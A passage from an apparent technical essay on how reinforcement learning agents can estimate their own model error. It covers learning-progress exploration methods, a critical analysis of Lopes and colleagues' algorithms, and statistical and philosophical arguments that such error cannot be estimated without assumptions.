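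The agent's actions also determine which forecasts it can score. Both models can forecast the result of moving right before the agent does so, which makes the comparison fair, but their forecasts for moving up remain untested. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an observer compares two decision-makers but sees only the results of the options they choose. The observer can find out which is better, but only by accepting some loss in decision quality. Similarly, an agent may have to take actions that look inferior to test its models on them.

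Forecasts many steps ahead are another difficulty. Dawid developed the theory for one step at a time, and in the 2023 conversation he says of forecasts made every day for a week ahead, "I don't know what to do with it". Choe and Ramdas extend their comparison to forecasts made several steps ahead. But a planner's long forecasts assume a particular sequence of actions, and an agent that replans after every step may never carry out that sequence.

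An agent can keep scoring its forecasts indefinitely. If the future differs from the past, the model's losses will rise and bets against it will start to win, which is how some drift monitors work. This is a reasonable approach when mistakes do little harm, but the agent learns of the problem only after making bad forecasts, and a robot at the top of a staircase could be destroyed by the first one.

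A stronger reply does not need the assumption about the future. The agent can combine several models, starting with equal weights and multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to each outcome. With N models, the combined probability of the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the N separate probabilities, so it is at least 1/N of the highest one. The combination's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the best model by at most ln N. For ten models this is 2.3 nats in total, or 0.0023 per outcome over 1,000 outcomes. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one an adversary chooses. However, it only limits loss relative to the best model, so if all ten models are bad, the combination may be bad too.

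Dawid goes further and denies that there are true probabilities to estimate. He says in the conversation that there is "just data", which people use models to understand. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for a model's absolute error, because there are only forecasts and outcomes to compare. That position is defensible for the weather or a baseball game, but much less convincing for a grid world or a simulated robot, where a programmer wrote the transition rule and can calculate the model's error exactly. Even if Dawid is right, an agent about to enter an unfamiliar cell still has to decide how far to trust its model there without any scores from that cell.

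## Judging error from how much the model has recently changed

An agent that tracks how well its predictions match outcomes can also compare its current model with the version it had before the last few outcomes. If the current model predicts better, the agent has just corrected an error. If the two predict equally well, there may be little left to learn. Some researchers therefore use this improvement, called learning progress, as a guide to where a model is still inaccurate.

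The main attraction is that the noise floor cancels when any two models are compared on the same outcomes, so the agent can see its model improving without knowing how random the world is.

A large recent change is also itself evidence of error. Suppose ten more attempts in the slippery cell move the agent's estimate for "right" from 0.7 to 0.5. If the world is stationary, at least one of these estimates must be wrong by 0.1 or more, because they are 0.2 apart. The agent needs no prior to conclude this. It can't tell from the change which estimate was wrong, although the newer one is based on more data.

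Learning progress can also show that a task is too difficult for now. Lopes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that cannot learn to repair a cupboard until it knows how to handle tools. Each failed repair adds to the robot's visit count, so R-MAX would eventually treat the cupboard as known. A robot that tracked its learning progress would notice that its predictions were not improving and could practice handling tools instead.

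### From rewarding errors to rewarding improvement

The idea comes from early work on artificial curiosity. The earlier of two designs that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991 rewarded an agent whenever its model made a wrong prediction. The agent sought out situations it predicted badly, and as its model improved there, the reward shrank and the agent moved on. In a random environment, however, the errors never stop, so the agent keeps collecting rewards where it can learn nothing. Schmidhuber (1991) described this failure in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* and proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead.

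The new design added a second network that learned to predict the size of the model's error in each situation. After every action, the agent adjusted both networks to fit what had happened. Its reward was the amount by which this adjustment lowered the predicted error. In a purely random situation, the predicted error eventually levelled off at a high value, so the reward disappeared.

Schmidhuber tested the design in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. This result is encouraging, but he did not compare the design with the earlier one, which rewarded errors. He also measured error only on the deterministic reactions, which the agent itself could not identify.

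The same paper suggests rewarding changes in the model's predictions or network weights, without measuring error. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) lists a 1995 version that used the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. A large change by these measures doesn't necessarily mean the model has improved, since an unlucky run of outcomes can make it less accurate.

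Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, adapted the idea for robots that can do many things. They warn that a robot rewarded for errors might keep running into a wall because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce. Rewarding any fall in recent error causes another problem. If a robot's average error is 0.5 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it follows a moving light, switching from gripping to following lowers its error by 0.4 without teaching it anything. Bliek (2013), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents*, notes that such an agent may alternate between easy and hard situations to make its error rise and fall. A simulated camera that Bliek rewarded for progress did not do this, but everything in its environment was learnable.

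Oudeyer and colleagues solved the problem by comparing errors only within similar situations. Their robot gradually divides its combinations of sensor readings and actions into regions, and keeps a separate predictor and list of errors for each one. To calculate progress in a region, it averages about 25 recent errors and subtracts the result from the same average taken 15 predictions earlier. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, which can distort a comparison before and after a single experience, as in Schmidhuber's design. Some chance variation remains, because if single errors vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages still has a standard deviation of about 0.2σ.

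In one experiment, a real robot explored a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. It began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. More recently, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reported that in environments with several kinds of noise, a learning-progress reward made exploration more efficient than rewards based on prediction error did.

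People also seem to respond to learning progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked 382 people to guess which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. Three families of monsters had preferences that followed rules of increasing difficulty, and a fourth had random preferences. Participants chose a family for each of 250 guesses, and the statistical models that best explained their choices included learning progress. Yet sensitivity to progress did not keep participants away from the random family, which they could not learn to predict. Those told to learn as much as possible for a test spent 37% of their guesses on it, compared with 23% among those free to do as they liked.

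Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that adults stayed longer in environments where they were making more progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), they found a similar preference in 102 young children. These findings show what people choose to explore, but provide little evidence about how accurately people can judge their own errors.

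### How Lopes and colleagues measure progress

Lopes and colleagues connected this tradition to algorithms with formal guarantees. They first considered a simpler rule that treats a state and action as known once the loss falls below a fixed threshold. This threshold is hard to set because the noise floor is unknown. In a cell where "right" works 60% of the time and the other four results (up, down, left and staying put) each have a 10% chance, even a perfect model has an expected loss of 1.23 nats, so it would never pass a threshold of 1 nat. The 50/50 model of the lamp switch has a loss of 0.69 nats and would pass immediately.

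Their estimate uses the change in loss instead. Suppose the agent has tried an action n times in a cell. It calculates the leave-one-out loss using all n outcomes, then does the same without the last k:

estimated progress = loss without the last k outcomes − loss with all n

A small result means the last k visits did little to improve the model. Lopes and colleagues call this estimate ζ̂ (zeta-hat) and treat it as roughly what the agent would get by testing the old and new models on all n outcomes.

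The two calculations have nearly the same average, but chance affects them very differently. For the 60% cell with n = 100 and k = 10, the usual large-sample approximations give these figures in nats:

| Calculation | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out loss on 90 outcomes, minus leave-one-out loss on all 100 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Loss of old model on all 100, minus loss of new model on all 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

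In the leave-one-out version, the last ten outcomes change the average loss even if they barely change the model. Seven failures in ten attempts raise the loss, and ten successes lower it. This effect is about 13 times as large as the average progress, so the estimate is negative nearly half the time. Schmidhuber's remedy is to test both the old and the new model on the same data.

When the old and new models are both tested on the data the new one was learned from, the measured improvement can never be negative, because a model learned by counting fits its own data at least as well as an older version does. The improvement equals the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities, so it measures how much the model has changed. If the last ten outcomes were unrepresentative and made the model worse, the agent would still record progress.

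Researchers also disagree about how to treat negative progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that an agent should ignore the sign, because rising errors are as good a reason to explore as falling ones. They add that the field has no standard formula for learning progress. Ignoring the sign makes sense for large changes, but it also stops chance fluctuations from cancelling out. In the 60% cell, the absolute value of the leave-one-out estimate would average 0.023 nats, about ten times the real progress.

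Lopes and colleagues use their measure in two algorithms. One is a version of R-MAX that treats an action as known when its progress falls below a threshold, instead of when its count passes one. The other replaces the Bayesian bonus with

β / (1 + 1/√ζ)

where ζ is the estimated progress plus a safety margin. The square root makes sense because average progress in a stationary cell falls in proportion to 1/n². Its inverse square root therefore grows in proportion to n, and takes the place of the visit count.

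### From the fall in error to the remaining error

A cautious planner needs to know how much model error is left. The agent can estimate this from progress, which measures how much the error has fallen, if it knows the shape of the learning curve. For a model learned by counting, with five outcomes, the (K − 1)/(2n) formula gives an average error of 4/180, or 0.0222 nats, after 90 visits and 4/200, or 0.02 nats, after 100. The last ten visits therefore lowered the error by 0.0022 nats.

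An agent that knew only this fall could work backwards. If model error has the form c/n, the fall over the last k visits is ck/[n(n − k)], and therefore

remaining error = fall × (n − k)/k

Here the multiplier is 90/10, or 9, which turns 0.0022 back into 0.02. The agent does not have to know c or the noise floor. This is the best justification for reading accuracy from change, but it depends on the error falling as 1/n. The same rule gives the wrong answer for other learning curves:

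| Model error after n visits | True error at n = 100 | Fall over last 10 visits | Error inferred by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/n | 0.020 | 0.0022 | 0.020 |
| 0.2/√n | 0.020 | 0.0011 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 + 2/n | 0.320 | 0.0022 | 0.020 |

A model that learns more slowly looks about twice as accurate as it is. In the last row, the model class is misspecified, which leaves a permanent error of 0.3 nats. This error does not affect the fall, so the agent underestimates its error by a factor of 16.

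It could try to learn the shape of the curve by recording its average loss at several values of n and fitting a formula such as

loss = A + c/nᵃ

But the constant A combines the noise floor with any permanent model error, so even from a perfect fit the agent could learn only how much of its error more data would remove. In practice the fit would be rough, because chance affects each loss. Ten and colleagues mention a related difficulty in research on how students should divide their study time. The best division depends heavily on the shape of the expected learning curve, which learners do not know.

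This limitation may not matter much for exploration. An agent choosing where to collect data needs to estimate where more data will help, and recent progress is a reasonable guide to that. The household robot is right to leave the cupboard alone while its predictions there aren't improving. But those predictions are still poor, and a planner that took the lack of progress as a sign of accuracy would rely on them.

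### The guarantee and its safety margin

Lopes and colleagues support their method with four lemmas. They describe the analysis as a sanity check for the standard case of a stationary world with a finite number of states and a separate tally for each action.

1. Averaged over possible data, estimated progress falls in proportion to 1/n².
2. For any desired accuracy, there is a level of average progress below which the model is at least that accurate.
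3. If the observed progress plus a safety margin is below a threshold, the average progress is probably below it too.
4. With a suitable threshold, the modified R-MAX is efficient. In other words, the number of steps on which its policy is clearly worse than the best one is, with high probability, at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

The second lemma contains the inference from change to accuracy. The inference works because, in this setting, average progress depends almost entirely on the number of visits. With five outcomes and k = 10, average progress below 0.0022 nats means the agent has made more than 100 visits. A threshold on average progress is therefore a threshold on the visit count, which the agent could use directly. Once the agent has seen each outcome several times, average progress is also about the same in a quiet cell as in a noisy one. The lemma doesn't support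 using progress where counts fail, such as when the model is misspecified or the world changes.

The agent also never sees the average. It has one set of outcomes, and its estimate may be small by luck. Lopes and colleagues therefore add a margin:

ζ = ζ̂ + α√ν

Here ν is the variance of the individual leave-one-out losses, and α sets the confidence level. Under the normal approximation in their proof, 90% confidence requires α = 1.28.

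The trouble is that ν describes the spread of single losses, whereas ζ̂ is a difference between averages. Averages become more stable as data accumulate, but the spread of single losses does not shrink. In the 60% cell, a success costs the perfect model 0.51 nats and any other result costs 2.30. The standard deviation is

√(0.6 × 0.4) × (2.30 − 0.51) = 0.88 nats

and √ν stays close to that value after a hundred visits or a million. If the losses were uncorrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.88/√n, which is 0.088 after 100 visits. The margin is therefore safe, but it is ten times larger than the uncertainty in the average loss and about 30 times larger than the uncertainty in ζ̂.

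This undermines the claim that noisy states eventually become known. To accept the cell when its average model error reaches 0.02 nats, the agent would need a threshold of about 0.0022. The margin alone exceeds that threshold unless α is below 0.0025, which corresponds to a confidence of 50.1%. At 90% confidence the margin is 1.12 nats, so the cell never becomes known if the threshold is lower than that. The modified R-MAX would go on assigning it the highest possible reward, and the agent could keep returning to a cell it had already learned, which learning progress was supposed to prevent.

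Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 1.2 nats, the cell would become known after about 22 visits on average, when its model error was still around 0.09 nats. The published proof of the fourth lemma is an argument that known states have accurate models, but an efficiency guarantee also requires states to become known after a reasonable number of visits. The progress bonus has the same weakness. At 90% confidence, it never falls below about 0.51β in this cell, slightly more than the Bayesian bonus for an action the agent has tried once.

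The margin also doesn't measure noise consistently. In a cell where all five outcomes are equally likely, a perfect model has the same loss every time, so √ν shrinks towards zero as the model improves. The most random cell possible therefore gets almost no margin, while the more predictable 60% cell gets a large one.

A margin based on the actual uncertainty in ζ̂ would shrink with more data. With this margin, a threshold of 0.0022 and 90% confidence, the 60% cell would become known after roughly 1,600 visits using the leave-one-out estimate, or 140 if the agent tested both models on the same data. But to calculate that uncertainty, the agent must assume how the losses are correlated. Any two leave-one-out losses come from models that share almost all their data, so an unlucky data set can raise all the losses together. The agent has only one data set, and the spread between its losses does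 not show a shift common to all of them.

Lopes and colleagues base their treatment of these correlations on Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet's 2004 paper *No unbiased estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation*, whose title states its main result. (In k-fold cross-validation, the learner leaves out the data one batch at a time, in k batches. Leave-one-out is the case where each batch is a single outcome.) Lopes and colleagues write that setting the correlations to zero overestimates the variance, but it underestimates the variance when the correlations are positive, because positive correlations make an average less stable. Their margin is still safe because they never divide ν by n, and the variance of an average cannot exceed the variance of its terms when the terms all have the same variance. In a cell learned by counting, the correlations should be small enough to ignore,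 so dividing by n would be a reasonable correction. For a neural network, the agent would have to assume without evidence that the correlations are that small.

### Testing the method in the grid world

Lopes and colleagues compared their two algorithms with R-MAX, the Bayesian bonus and a simple agent that sometimes acts at random. They used the 25-cell grid world, set k to 10, and returned the agent to the start every 30 steps. At intervals they took the best policy according to the agent's model and calculated how much less it would earn than the truly best policy. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

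In the first experiment, the older methods received correct information. The Bayesian agent had the right prior, and R-MAX had a suitable threshold for each state. Both new algorithms still found the best policy without this help, in only moderately more steps. The agent that sometimes acted at random did not find it in a reasonable time.

The second experiment gave R-MAX and the Bayesian agent wrong thresholds and priors, drawn at random from between the lowest and highest correct values. Neither found the best policy any longer, because they spent too long on states they had already learned and too little on others. The new algorithms, which don't need these settings, succeeded again. This shows the value of not needing them, but the test was hard on R-MAX because a user who didn't know the right thresholds could choose one large value for every state. Lopes and colleagues accept that R-MAX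 would then take longer instead of failing.

In the third experiment, after 900 steps, the team rearranged the transition probabilities of one state on the best path. R-MAX and the Bayesian agent did not recover, because their counts gave them no reason to explore the state again. The new algorithms returned to it and adapted. But a sudden change makes the loss rise at first, so a formula that rewards falling loss does not explain this success.

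The description of the environment probably swaps two parameter values. The team reports drawing the transition probabilities from Dirichlet distributions, with a parameter of 0.1 for the noisy states and 1.0 for the others, but a small parameter puts most of the probability on one outcome. If each action has five possible results, the average noise floor would be 0.46 nats in the noisy states and 1.28 nats in the ordinary ones. Repeating an action would give the same result 73% of the time in the noisy states but only 33% of the time in the ordinary ones, where an intended move would succeed 46% of the time on average. This contradicts the statement that the noisy states are less predictable and that the best path avoids them. If the swap is only in the text, it does not affect the results.

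The article also does not give the value of α, which determines how much the safety margin matters, or define progress for an action tried fewer than ten times. The world has 125 combinations of state and action, so 900 steps spread evenly would give each one only about seven attempts. In *[∼Re] Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024) tried to repeat the experiments. They tested several readings of the original text and tuned the parameters separately for each one to match the published graphs as closely as possible. Because of gaps in the protocol, they reproduced the results only in part.

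The original experiments also leave out the most direct test, which is to compare the model with the true probabilities wherever estimated progress was low. Lopes and colleagues knew those probabilities for every cell but reported only the quality of the resulting policies, which depends mainly on the cells along the good routes. An agent can find the best path with a poor model of the cells it avoids, as long as the errors there don't make those cells look attractive.

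## The case that no estimate is possible without assumptions

An agent can use counts, ensembles or learning progress to estimate its model error only if it assumes something about the world, such as a sound prior or a known learning curve. Comparing forecasts requires assuming less, but it doesn't measure the error of any single model. Several results from statistics, machine learning and philosophy suggest that no method could estimate model error without such assumptions.

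### Fair coins and fixed outcomes

Suppose every situation the agent meets is new, as with camera images that never repeat exactly, and each ends in success or failure. In one world, a fair coin flip decides each outcome when the agent meets the situation. In another, each situation has a fixed outcome, chosen in advance by a fair coin flip. In both worlds, the agent sees a list of situations with successes and failures in no particular pattern. A model that always forecasts 50% has no error in the first world. In the second, every true probability is 0 or 1, so the same forecast is off by 50 percentage points in every situation.

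Barber turned this problem into a theorem about confidence intervals. The agent receives any number of independent examples from one source, then a new situation, and must give an interval for the true probability of success there. A method is valid if its intervals contain the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the source. This is a mild requirement, because the 90% is an average over new situations and the method may do badly on some of them. Barber proves that if no exact situation ever recurs, every valid method has this limitation:

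**In the fair-coin world, a valid 90% interval has an average length of at least 0.9, however much data the agent has.**

Since a probability must lie between 0 and 1 anyway, such an interval says almost nothing.

The proof uses a world in which each situation has a success probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, chosen by a coin flip. The data again look like fair coin flips, so they don't reveal which value applies. A valid method's interval must still contain the true probability at least 90% of the time. So the chance that the interval contains 0.3 and the chance that it contains 0.7 must average at least 0.9. The same holds for 0.2 and 0.8, and for every other pair that adds up to 1. The average length of an interval is the sum of these chances over all the numbers from 0 to 1, so it is also at least 0.9.

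Barber also constructs a valid method that approaches the minimum as the data grow. In the fair-coin world, it amounts to returning the interval from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval the rest of the time.

The minimum depends on how noisy the world is. If the rarer outcome has the same probability t in every situation, Barber's formula for 90% intervals gives 1 − 0.05/t when t is above 0.1, and 5t otherwise:

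| Probability of the rarer outcome | Minimum average length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 |

An agent in a nearly deterministic world can therefore have short intervals without further assumptions.

The theorem covers only outcomes with two possible values. For numerical outcomes with no upper limit, such as unbounded rewards, Barber shows that the intervals must have infinite average length. An enormous reward that is too rare to appear in the data could still shift the true average by any amount. For numerical outcomes between fixed limits, a valid interval for the average could become very short in some cases, such as when the outcome is always exactly 0.5.

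The result doesn't apply to the 25-cell grid world, where the agent returns to the same cells, and elsewhere a second outcome from each situation would be enough to weaken it. It also matters less for planning than it seems to. As long as no situation recurs, any plan yields the same average reward in the fair-coin world as in the world of fixed outcomes, so an error that no learner could correct doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The errors that do reduce it follow a pattern the model has missed, and a better model could find that pattern and make forecasts that score better. The sceptic can reply that an agent that has looked for a pattern and failed to find one doesn't know whether one exists.

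The agent can also settle for an average over many situations. With 1,000 outcomes from situations where its model forecast 50%, it can estimate their average success probability to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This works whether each probability is 0.5 or half of them are 0 and half are 1, so the agent still doesn't know which is the case.

### Training a learner to report its ignorance

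Another approach is to train the model to report how unsure it is. For a coin flip, the model gives a *second-order* forecast, which spreads belief over the possible probabilities of heads instead of giving a single one. A narrow spread means low reported uncertainty about that probability. Training with a proper loss, which rewards accuracy, improves ordinary forecasts, so researchers have designed losses meant to do the same for second-order forecasts.

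Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that a popular loss of this kind rewards false confidence. It averages the ordinary loss over all the probabilities the learner considers possible. Suppose the learner thinks the chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.8, with equal odds:

| Report | Loss if heads | Loss if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.8, with equal odds | 0.367 | 1.263 |
| Certainly 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 |

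The loss is lower when the learner assigns full confidence to a single value for the chance of heads, whichever way the coin lands. A learner trained on this loss therefore assigns full confidence to the share of heads in its data, whether the data contain ten tosses or ten thousand.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty, weighted by a number λ, for departing from a uniform distribution of belief. The learner then reports some uncertainty, but λ determines how much. For a coin, the report that minimises average penalised log loss is the one a Bayesian with a uniform prior would give after 1/λ tosses. If λ is 0.1, the learner reports the uncertainty appropriate to ten tosses even after ten thousand. Setting λ to one over the number of tosses would give the correct Bayesian answer, but only for a uniform prior.

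Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether any loss function would make a learner expect its lowest loss from reporting exactly what it believes. A simple example shows why none exists. One learner is certain that a coin is fair, and another is certain that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. Both give heads a probability of 50%. Since the loss depends only on the report and the outcome, both learners expect the same loss from any report. If "certainly fair" is the best report for the first learner, it is also the best for the second, even though the second is certain the coin is not fair.

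Under certain conditions, the theorem in their January 2023 version also rules out losses for which an honest report only ties with other reports. This claim is too strong. With two possible outcomes, the squared error of the learner's average forecast meets one set of these conditions, yet no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. But this loss does not depend on the spread of the learner's belief, so it gives the learner no incentive to report its ignorance correctly, and the main conclusion still holds.

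Bengs and colleagues argue that to score beliefs about a probability, a trainer would need a sample of true probabilities, but each situation has only one true probability, and nobody observes it. They conclude that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian and requires a prior, which influences how much ignorance the learner reports.

This is a strong argument against networks trained to state their own uncertainty from single outcomes. It is much weaker against Bayesian tallies and ensembles, which need no special loss function. But both still depend on assumptions the designer chose before seeing the data, as the sceptics claim.

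### Two environments with the same data

Reinforcement learning has its own example of an error that the agent cannot measure. Many agents learn a *value function*, v, which estimates the total future reward from each state. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = average of [r + γv(s′)]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The *Bellman error* of an estimate is the difference between the two sides of the equation. It seems like a good way for an agent to check itself without knowing the true values, because it compares the agent's estimates with each other and with observed rewards.

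Sutton and Barto showed in their 2018 textbook that an agent cannot always estimate this error, however much experience it has. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, take that result as a starting point. It concerns agents that cannot tell some states apart, and the proof uses two small environments without any choice of action:

- The first has two states, A and B. A always leads to B with a reward of 0. From B, the agent either stays there with a reward of −1 or returns to A with a reward of 1, with equal probability.
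- The second has three states, A, B and B′, but B and B′ look identical to the agent. A leads to B or B′ with equal probability and a reward of 0. B always returns to A with a reward of 1. B′ always gives a reward of −1 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability.

In both environments the agent sees an A followed by a run of apparent Bs. Each B brings a reward of −1 except the last, which brings 1. The probability of a run of length k is 1/2ᵏ in both, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

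If the agent estimates every value as zero, the Bellman error is zero everywhere in the first environment, because the rewards from B average zero. In the second, B is always followed by 1 and B′ by −1, so the squared error is 1 in each. The agent spends a third of its time in each of the three states, so the mean squared error is 2/3. The estimates that minimise the error are zero for both states in the first environment, but in the second, with γ close to 1, they are about −0.5 for A and 0 for the apparent Bs. An agent that tried to minimise its Bellman error could therefore not determine which estimates to choose.

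Eberhard and colleagues reply by changing the definition. Their *Bellman risk* compares the two sides of the equation after averaging over all the states that look the same to the agent. In the second environment, half of the apparent Bs give 1 and half give −1, so the average is zero, as in the first environment. They prove that environments with identical data always have the same Bellman risk, provided the share of time the agent spends in each state settles in the long run.

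The redefined error can also lead to better decisions. In one of their examples, an agent can leave at once for a reward of 1 or enter a corridor of cells that all look alike. With ten cells, the agent gets a reward of −1 for entering, −9 in total for the nine steps along the corridor, and 10 for exiting, so the trip's total reward is 0. Minimising the Bellman error gives the corridor cells a value of 10, which makes the trip look worth 9. Minimising the Bellman risk gives them a value of 1, and the agent correctly leaves at once.

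This reply also works for model error, if the true probabilities are those conditional on what the agent observes. An apparent B leads to another apparent B half the time in both environments, and the agent can learn that by counting. But it needs many visits to each observation to estimate these averages, so if no observation recurs, it faces Barber's problem again.

A small Bellman error would not guarantee accurate values even if the agent could measure it. Suppose every estimate is 100 too high and γ is 0.99. The left side of the equation is then 100 too high and the right side 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger et al., 2022) proves that at this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. In the paper's experiments, agents trained to directly minimise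 the Bellman error achieved a lower Bellman error than agents trained by a standard iterative method, but their values were less accurate, even with a million steps of experience from the policy they were evaluating.

Gaps in the data weaken the check further. If the agent has seen one state lead to another but has no data from the second, it can set the second state's value to fit the first's. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the Bellman error on the data can then be zero while the value error is arbitrarily large. Similarly, if a planner solves its learned model exactly, the Bellman error calculated inside that model is zero, however wrong the model is.

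### Checking a gauge against its own readings

Philosophers have studied this kind of self-check since Jonathan Vogel published an example in 2000. A driver called Roxanne sees that her fuel gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then counts the reading as correct because it matches her conclusion. She does the same the next day, when the gauge reads "¼". After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and concludes that it is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

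Philosophers call Roxanne's reasoning *bootstrapping*. Her conclusion may be true, but her method gives her no reason to believe it. Still, it is hard to say which step was wrong. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses the example as a problem for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no evidence against it. If the gauge is reliable, each of her steps seems to meet this standard.

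Stewart Cohen calls knowledge of this sort "easy knowledge". Someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it isn't a white table under red light. The inference is valid, but looking at the table didn't test the lighting. Cohen (2010) describes the dilemma behind such cases in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. People seem to need a reason to think perception is reliable before they can trust what they see. They also seem able to get that reason only by trusting what they see. Accepting both claims means that no perceptual beliefs are justified, but rejecting the first makes it hard to explain what Roxanne did wrong.

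An agent that tests its model on outcomes simulated by that same model is in Roxanne's position, since the forecasts will match the outcomes apart from chance. Other self-checks contain more evidence:

| Self-check | Outcomes used | What the agent has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model on its own simulations | None | The model |
| Bellman error inside the model | None | The model |
| Agreement within an ensemble | Only those used in training | That the members err differently |
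| Bayesian error bar | Only those in the tallies | The prior |
| Improvement on the data just learned from | Only those used in training | That these data were representative |
| Loss on held-out or future outcomes | New ones | The sensors |

One response to bootstrapping is to require a source of beliefs to pass a test by some other method. Roxanne could use a dipstick, or drive until the engine stops. Either test might show that the gauge is wrong, which her record of the gauge's own readings could not. An agent that commits to a forecast and then acts can also be shown wrong, because the next state doesn't depend on what the model predicted. This prequential approach is therefore not circular in the way Roxanne's record was.

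Ensembles are an intermediate case because disagreement among their models is evidence of error, but the models may agree only because they share a source of error.

Even with new outcomes, an agent's error estimate can remain partly circular if the agent, like Dreamer, predicts its own internal descriptions of images, because it then checks its predictions against descriptions it produced itself. If the network that produces them gave every image the same description, the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. Designers have to test the descriptions another way, such as by checking whether the agent can reconstruct the images from them.

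### Certainty about one's own calibration

A Bayesian agent has a more sophisticated version of Roxanne's problem. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a coherent Bayesian, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, expects to be well calibrated in the long run. As Oakes (1985) restates the result, the forecaster's own prior assigns probability one to its being well calibrated, provided it learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

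Each forecast is the agent's best estimate given everything it has seen. By the agent's reckoning, the difference between outcome and forecast therefore averages zero at every step, and the differences cannot build up in one direction. But this calculation uses the agent's prior throughout. An agent that is certain that "right" works 98% of the time in the slippery cell, independently on each attempt, is also certain that its 98% forecasts will be well calibrated. If only 80% of its attempts succeed, it will still forecast 98%, because its prior gives every other rate zero probability.

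Dawid thought the theorem had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". A coherent forecaster cannot doubt its own calibration, though a sensible one should be able to. A prior that guaranteed calibration on every possible sequence of outcomes would remove the difficulty, but Oakes proved that no such prior exists. For any fixed rule for forecasting rain, there is a possible sequence of weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and on that sequence the forecaster is badly calibrated forever.

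*The calibration question* (1984) defends the Bayesian by rejecting long-run frequency as the standard, arguing that it is irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. The article proposes a definition under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This avoids the paradox but does not help a planner, because a test that every coherent agent passes cannot detect a bad model.

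Even perfect calibration would not be enough for a planner. If every coin is either double-headed or double-tailed and marked to show which, a forecaster that ignores the marks and always gives the overall share of heads as its probability is perfectly calibrated but has a large model error.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) extends the complaint from calibration to learning in general. Theorems show that a Bayesian who gives some probability to every hypothesis will, with probability one, approach the truth as data accumulate, but that probability again comes from the agent's own prior. Belot shows that infinitely many data sequences would keep any given Bayesian agent from the truth, and that such sequences are typical for agents who are open-minded in a certain sense. The agent must still give these sequences a total probability of zero.

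Belot's argument depends on using "typical" in its topological sense, not a probabilistic one. In some infinite sequences of coin tosses, the share of heads swings for ever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Any finite run of tosses could continue this way, and such sequences are topologically typical, but a fair coin has zero probability of producing one. An agent that ignores them may be right about which worlds are likely, although this defence relies on a probability judgment, which is what Belot questions.

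Later work has narrowed the objection without removing it. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems in which learning the truth is typical even in the topological sense, but proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not. *Bayesian Humility* (2016) argues that Belot's argument fails against Bayesians who give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. These Bayesians can admit that they may never reach the truth. However, *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) shows that proposals of this kind are hardly more modest, because they allow an agent to become certain of a false hypothesis.

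These results show that an agent's confidence in its own methods isn't evidence that they work, though a long record of actual forecasts could show that the prior was bad. The results concern infinite sequences, which no real agent sees, so they don't predict how a robot will fare.

### Estimates under stated assumptions

The sceptics show that no method works in every possible world. The general reply is that an engineer only needs one that works in the kind of world the agent is likely to face. Even Barber's theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source.

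A small example shows how much an assumption can help. Suppose an agent has tried the action "right" once in each of 1,000 cells of an endless grid, and it worked in 500 of them. What is the probability that it will work in a new cell?

| Assumption about the cells | 90% interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | Depends on the method | At least 0.9 on average, if the outcomes are fair coin flips |
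| Each cell is within 0.1 of the average | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.25 |
| All cells have the same probability | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.05 |

The agent pays for a weaker assumption with a wider interval, and anyone who doubts the assumption can see what depends on it.

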